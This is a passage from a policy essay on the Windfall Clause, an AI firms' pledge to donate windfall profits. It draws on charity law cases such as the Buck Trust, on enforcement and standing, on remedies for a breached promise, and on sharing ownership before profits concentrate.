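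Seats on the committee did little to protect Chad's rules for oil money. The committee controlled payments, a power many advisory bodies lack, but others could rewrite the law it worked under. Its members would have needed a veto over changes to that law, and even then they would have depended on a court willing to rule against the president.

Norway's flexible rule lasted and Chad's strict ones failed, but three cases cannot show that flexibility was the reason. The World Bank insisted on strict rules for Chad because it did not trust the government, while Norway could manage with a loose guideline because its parties largely trusted one another. Strict rules were therefore used where any rules were more likely to fail. Norway was also a stable democracy long before it found oil, whereas Chad had been through decades of civil war, so we cannot know whether Norway's guideline would have worked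 there. These are also three of the best-known oil funds, and less famous ones might show a different pattern.

None of the three cases tests a promise to share money with foreigners, either. A Chadian villager at least lived in the country that broke the promise, while the farmer in Malawi would depend on a firm or government abroad, with no local party, court or committee to argue for her.

Chad's early repayment of its World Bank loans is the most relevant warning for a Windfall Clause. The Bank's power came from those loans, which mattered less as Chad grew richer. A firm that earned a windfall could likewise become too powerful for whoever had to enforce its promise. The firm could reduce this risk by giving shares to an independent trustee when it signs, while they are worth a small fraction of what they may be worth later. The firm might still try to dilute the shares or withhold dividends,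 but the trustee would already own an asset that it could sell or defend in court.

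## How does charity law let purposes change, and who can enforce them?

The trustees of a private charitable fund generally have to carry out the donor's purpose, even decades after the donor has died, and usually need a court's permission to change it. A parliament, by contrast, can rewrite its rules for oil money by passing another law. A Windfall Clause distributor would probably be a charity or something like one, so its drafters would need to know how trustees can replace a purpose that no longer makes sense, and who can sue them for ignoring one that still does.

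### Should dead donors control how the living spend?

The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that a donor's instructions should bind trustees only for as far ahead as a person can reasonably foresee. After that, he would have let the state redirect the money to something useful. In an 1833 essay on church and corporate property, he argued that donors might have changed their minds the next day, so it was strange to obey them for centuries. But Mill wanted to keep endowments, and in 1869 he defended them as a way to support ideas that most people disliked.

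Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, acted on a similar view. In 1928 he told the trustees of his $20 million fund to spend all of it within 25 years of his death. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald's Crusade*, adapted from a biography by his grandson, describes the outdated gifts he cited as examples. Bryan Mullanphy had left money for travellers stranded in St. Louis on their way west by covered wagon, a need that faded when the railways came. Benjamin Franklin had left money for young craftsmen who had served an apprenticeship, a group that had largely disappeared. Rosenwald also worried about how permanence affected trustees, and in a birthday message printed in the Jewish Daily Bulletin he blamed permanent funds for building up "bureaucratic groups of men".

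Harvard's president, A. Lawrence Lowell, doubted that later generations would be as generous as Rosenwald assumed. Another correspondent observed that many donors want a lasting monument to themselves. That is one version of the most common objection, that people will give less if somebody can override their wishes later. The Massachusetts Attorney General shared this concern and joined the other side in one trust case to warn that an appeals court's ruling could discourage charitable bequests.

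Nobody seems to have measured whether donors give less when courts can redirect their gifts. Dale (1987), in *The Buck Trust*, knew of no data and suggested checking whether giving fell in Britain after a 1960 law made charitable purposes much easier to change. Suppose courts redirected one gift in ten, and each redirected dollar then did twice as much good. If giving stayed the same, the total good would rise by 10%, so redirection would do more good overall unless giving fell by more than about 9%.

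A firm that signs a Windfall Clause for public goodwill may not care whether its money buys malaria nets or vaccines in 2060, but it would probably object if trustees could give the money to a rival.

### Three ways to change a charity's instructions

American law offers three main routes.

| Route | What it can change | Who starts it | What they must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cy-près | The purpose | Usually the trustees, sometimes the attorney general or another interested party | The purpose has become illegal, impossible or impracticable, and the donor wished to help charity in general | A court |
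| Deviation | Mostly how the trust runs | Usually the trustees | The donor did not foresee the circumstances, and the change would serve the purpose better | A court |
| Variance power | The purpose or the recipient | The board of a community foundation | Whatever the foundation's own rules require | The board, though a court may review its decision |

Cy-près comes from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". The Mullanphy gift was a straightforward case. A court eventually changed its terms because people no longer travelled by wagon train.

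Showing what the donor would have wanted is often harder. In 2005 Fisk University in Tennessee, short of money, asked to sell two paintings from a collection that the artist Georgia O'Keeffe had given it on condition that it sold nothing. One court decided that O'Keeffe cared only about her specific plan, but a higher court decided that she had wanted more generally to promote the study of art in the South. The university eventually sold a half share in the collection to an Arkansas museum for $30 million, and the litigation ended in 2012.

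According to *Beyond Donor Intent*, under the traditional rules, when a gift's purpose fails and nobody can prove that the donor had a general charitable wish, the money goes back to the donor or the donor's estate. A firm that had paid $488 billion to a distributor would have a strong reason to argue that the purpose had failed. Drafters can prevent this with a sentence or two stating that the firm gives up the money permanently and naming a second-choice purpose. Many states have also adopted the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that presumes the general wish unless someone proves otherwise.

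Deviation is meant for changes to the means, but courts can use it to allow large changes. The collector Albert Barnes ordered his trustees to leave every painting where it hung when he and his wife died. In 2004 a Pennsylvania court let them move the collection from a suburb to the centre of Philadelphia. For a windfall fund, paying people by phone instead of by cheque would clearly be a change of means, and replacing malaria nets with job retraining in Ohio would be a change of purpose. Replacing nets with a malaria vaccine could be either, depending on how the charter describes the aim.

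A community foundation manages gifts from many donors for the benefit of one area. Its variance power lets its board change a donor's instructions without first going to court, but this power has limits. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Court Says New York Community Trust Was Wrong to Redirect Earmarked Money* reports that a judge found one foundation did not have enough reason to end a charity's payments from six trusts. The ruling was believed to be the first in the United States on how far variance power extends, and an appeal was expected.

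### The bequest that outgrew its county

The Buck Trust in California is the closest precedent for a gift that grows far beyond expectation. Beryl Buck died in 1975 and left most of her estate to care for the needy in Marin County, north of San Francisco, and for other charitable purposes there. Her main asset was stock in a small oil company, which the tax authorities accepted as worth about $170 a share. In 1979 Shell bought the company for $3,665 a share, making the bequest worth $253 million.

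Marin was the second-richest county in the United States. Buck had chosen the San Francisco Foundation, a community foundation serving five counties, to distribute the money. In *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, the foundation recalls having to spend about $30 million a year on Marin, which had 7% of the Bay Area's people. This was three times what it spent in its other counties combined. Dividing the money by population would have given Marin about $2.1 million a year.

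The foundation's variance power required a unanimous vote of its distribution committee. In January 1984, four members voted to relax the restriction, two voted against and one abstained. Buck's lawyer later testified that he had not known about this power and would not have recommended the foundation if he had. A firm should know about any such power before it signs.

The committee treated its majority as enough to ask a court for cy-près. It wanted to spend part of the income in the other four counties after three years. It argued that the trust's growth, Marin's wealth and its neighbours' greater needs made the restriction "impracticable" and inefficient. It did not argue that spending everything in Marin was illegal or impossible, or that Marin had run out of needs. Its case was difficult from the start, because *Cy Pres Doctrine*, a table of state rules, records that a California court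 had interpreted the test as permanent impossibility or impracticability.

At the trial in 1986, Judge Homer Thompson excluded evidence about needs in other counties, but the foundation could still try to show that its grants in Marin were inefficient. Its staff testified about the weaknesses of grants they had praised, and the Marin charities that had received the money were furious. The foundation had paid a consultant who concluded that no amount of giving was likely to remove a community's legitimate needs.

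After nearly six months of trial, the foundation gave up its request and resigned as trustee. Some outside parties who wanted a share of the money continued to pursue the request, so Thompson still had to rule on it. He decided that inefficiency did not amount to impracticability and that Buck would have wanted the money to stay in Marin however much it was worth. Nobody appealed. Dale reports that the lawyers received more than $12 million from the trust, over a third of a year's income.

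The San Francisco Foundation still lists California's attorney general among its supporters. The attorney general's office had worried in 1980 that Marin might receive more charity than it could use, but by the time of the trial a new attorney general opposed the foundation. If a windfall fund depended on one official to protect it, that official's position could change in the same way.

Buck's will limited where trustees could spend the money but not who could benefit, so the outcome was less narrow than the ruling suggests. In 1987 Thompson considered 21 proposals for large projects that would benefit "all humankind", as the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund* put it, and chose three, including a centre for research on ageing. The new trustee, the Marin Community Foundation, reports in *Our History* that the trust has since given more than $1 billion to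 charities and schools in Marin and is still worth over $1 billion.

Dissatisfaction with the case helped persuade the drafters of the Uniform Trust Code to let courts change a purpose that has become wasteful. The San Francisco Foundation might not have succeeded even with that rule in place. Under a leading statement of American trust law, finding a better use for the money is not enough, and the money could still be put to reasonable use in Marin.

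Drafters of a windfall charter therefore shouldn't count on a court to widen a purpose that has become too small, but they can cap how much money that purpose receives. For example, a firm that wanted to help Ohio could reserve the first $1 billion a year for Ohio and send the rest to a global fund. In the Clause's worked example, the global fund would receive more than 99% of the money.

### Foundations that plan to close

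Closing a fund avoids much of the problem, because its purpose has less time to become outdated. The Alicia Patterson Foundation records that Rosenwald's fund closed in 1948, 16 years after he died. In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would spend about $200 billion over 20 years and close at the end of 2045. Its original charter had allowed it to continue for several decades after its founders died. The announcement gave organisations that rely on the foundation, such as Gavi, 20 years to find other donors.

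Most donors have not followed Rosenwald. In 1969 two members of Congress proposed that new foundations close within 25 years of the donor's death, but Congress did not adopt this. Donors can still make their foundations permanent, and those who do are probably the ones most attached to their own instructions.

A fund can spend much more each year if it has a closing date. At a 3% return, the $488 billion could support $14.6 billion of spending a year forever, or about $32.8 billion a year for 20 years. People born after the fund closed would get nothing directly, though they might benefit if the fund had eliminated a disease.

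A windfall fund could also apply the limit to each payment instead of the whole fund. If trustees had to spend each year's donation within 20 years, the fund could last as long as the profits did, but nobody's instructions would control a particular dollar for more than 20 years. The drafters would have to exempt any money they wanted to save for later generations.

### Who can take a charity to court?

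A charity has no shareholders to complain when managers waste its money, and its beneficiaries may be the public at large, so American law relies mainly on the state attorney general to sue. Trustees can sue one another, and courts sometimes hear suits from people with a special interest in the charity, but ordinary members of the public usually have no standing.

The Barnes collection shows how much it matters who can enforce a charity's purposes. In 1953 a journalist asked a court to make the gallery admit more of the public, and the court dismissed the case because he had no right to bring it. Seven years later the attorney general brought a similar complaint, and the gallery had to open to the public.

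Attorneys general can achieve a lot when they act, as their conditions on OpenAI's restructuring show. But most are elected politicians with many other duties. In 2002 the trustees of a Pennsylvania school for poor children planned to sell their controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company and spread the money across other investments. Many locals objected, and the attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale. The legal scholars Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick later estimated that stopping the sale cost the trust about $850 million.

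The farmer in Malawi would have even less protection. If the distributor were a Delaware charity, the main enforcer of its purposes would answer to Delaware voters, who might gain more from a thriving AI firm than from a clinic in Africa.

In 1999 the law professor Geoffrey Manne proposed a private alternative called "contract plaintiffs". A charity's founding document would give an outside organisation a contractual right to monitor the managers and sue them if they failed to pursue the charity's purpose. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest writing this right into the charter of their expert-run fund. The monitor could not replace the managers' judgement with its own, but it could sue if they spent money meant for malaria on something else.

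The monitor would need its own money and some independence from the people it watches. If the managers chose the monitor each year, they could replace a strict one with a lenient one. A charter could instead let a citizens' assembly choose the monitor for a fixed term and guarantee the monitor's budget. 0.01% of the $488 billion would provide nearly $49 million a year. The monitor should not earn a bonus for each case it wins, because that would encourage it to sue over trivial mistakes. Two monitors in different countries would be harder to bribe or intimidate than one.

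### Should everyone be able to sue?

O'Keefe and colleagues also raise the possibility of giving everyone standing, which would follow naturally from their Windfall Trust because everyone is a beneficiary of it. A farmer in Malawi could then challenge the trustees without first persuading an official in Delaware.

The cost of defending lawsuits would probably be manageable. If one person in a million sued each year, the trust would face about 8,200 lawsuits. At $100,000 each, they would cost $820 million to defend, or less than 0.2% of the money. Delay is a bigger danger, because a single judge who froze payments during a case could hold up money for billions of people. Courts in different countries might also give the trustees contradictory orders.

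The right people also probably would not sue. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $60, and the farmer could not afford one. A government that wanted more of the money, or a firm that wanted to stop paying, could easily find a beneficiary to sue on its behalf. Equal standing would therefore mainly help those who can afford lawyers.

Under English law, anyone with an interest in a charity can sue it, but they generally need permission from the charity regulator or a judge. A windfall trust could copy this by sending every complaint to one tribunal, which would combine similar cases and dismiss hopeless ones early. The trust could pay for a lawyer when, say, 1,000 recipients made the same complaint. The tribunal should hear complaints in local languages and accept evidence by phone, because otherwise a recipient such as a farmer would have no practical way to sue.

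### What if the firm breaks its promise?

So far the person being sued has been a trustee who already has the money. The distributor might also have to sue the firm to get the money.

American courts would probably treat the Clause as binding. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that these courts generally favour enforcing promises to charity, although California and New York also require that someone has acted on the promise, for example by setting up a distributor. Shareholders who thought the directors had no right to sign would have about three years to sue in Delaware. For a promise made in 2019, that period would end 38 years before the first windfall donation in the worked example. Once the firm had reported its profits, the court could calculate exactly what the firm owed.

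The firm might still refuse to pay and fight the claim in court. If it owed $488 billion and had a 40% chance of winning, refusing would save it about $195 billion on average, before legal costs. A contract could impose a large extra charge for breaking the promise, but English courts won't enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the other side's interest in having the promise kept.

A breach before the windfall would be harder to remedy. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a post on how the Clause would work in English law, warns that the distributor might have almost no useful remedy if a firm moved its most promising AI out of the distributor's reach, for instance by selling it to a company that had not signed the Clause.

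English courts award damages only for losses that both sides could have foreseen as a serious possibility when they signed. If a judge thought the firm would have had a 10% chance of owing $488 billion, damages for that year might be about $49 billion. If the judge dismissed the windfall as speculation, the distributor would get nothing for it. A court can sometimes order a firm to keep its promise, but usually won't if that would mean breaking a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith.

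O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a sale would not help the firm much, because the Clause would count the sale price as profit. This reply holds if everybody already knows the AI will earn a windfall. Suppose instead that, a year before the worked example, the AI has a 5% chance of earning $5 trillion and otherwise earns nothing. Ignoring later years, a buyer might pay $250 billion for it. That is just under the level at which the Clause starts to require donations, so the seller would owe nothing. If the firm had kept the AI, its expected donation would have been $24.4 billion. The buyer and seller could share that saving.

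The contract could close this gap by forbidding the firm from selling or licensing its most advanced AI to anyone who had not signed the Clause. The post on English law recommends such specific prohibitions because English courts tend to interpret general promises of good faith narrowly. It also suggests requiring the firm to give a day's notice before certain transfers, so that the distributor can ask a court to stop them. A month would be more realistic for a $250 billion sale.

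It would also help if the firm promised shares instead of cash, because English courts are more willing to order a firm to hand over something the other side cannot buy elsewhere, such as a special class of shares. The distributor should also promise the firm something in return, such as publicity for its donations, because the courts won't order anyone to carry out a purely one-sided promise.

### Would the firm be too powerful to sue?

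A court order is useful only if the company obeys it. The Collective Intelligence Project argues that a company rich enough to owe a windfall might ignore its commitment.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several protections, such as choosing courts in stable countries and making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees. They would also give the distributor access to any AI that could give the firm an advantage in court. This access would be valuable, but the firm would have to share its strongest legal tool with its opponent during a dispute worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

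The Collective Intelligence Project also expects governments to act before a company becomes so large. The American government broke up the Bell telephone system, whose revenue had peaked at about 0.4% of world output, and Britain eventually nationalised the East India Company. These cases partly weaken the first argument, since a government strong enough to break up an AI firm could also make it pay its debts. But that government might keep the money for its own citizens, and people in Kenya and Malawi could then lose their payments even though the government had controlled the firm.

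The organisation wrongly says that a firm with profits equal to 10% of world output would donate about 1.81% of those profits. Under the Clause's scale, the firm would owe 1% of the band from 0.1% to 1% of world output and 20% of the band from 1% to 10%, which adds up to 1.81% of *world output*, or about 18% of its profits. If world output were $268 trillion, the firm would owe about $4.8 trillion, not $485 billion. The donation would be ten times as large as the organisation says, but the firm would still keep about $22 trillion a year, so the worry about its power remains.

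### Sharing ownership and access earlier

The Collective Intelligence Project would rather spread the gains before they become concentrated, an approach it calls predistribution. Its ideas include giving more people shares in AI companies and giving the workers who help build AI more bargaining power. It would also have countries pool computing power, and have developers make new systems work in more languages before releasing them. Public money could pay for internet connections and steer AI towards education, health and farming, or towards tools that help workers instead of replacing them.

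The data labeller in Nairobi could earn more, and the farmer in Malawi could get crop advice in her own language, without waiting for any company to earn 1% of world output. They would also have something to lose if the company later tried to cut them off, which might make them more willing to organise.

But access alone would give them little control. The company could raise its prices or withdraw the service, and would keep the profits. Shares would give people a more lasting claim, but they are harder to obtain. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that buying large stakes in AI companies would be extremely expensive, and that boards often use takeover defences to stop anyone from acquiring more than 10% or 15%. Early sharing also costs a firm money immediately, while a Windfall Clause costs it little until it succeeds.

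The two approaches work well together, as the Collective Intelligence Project says. Suppose a firm gave the distributor 5% of its shares when it signed the Clause, and later made the $5 trillion profit in the worked example. Ignoring taxes, the Clause would provide $488 billion, and the shares would carry a claim to about $226 billion of the rest. If the firm refused to pay under the Clause, the distributor's shares would still carry a claim to $250 billion, so it would lose about two-thirds of the money instead of all of it.
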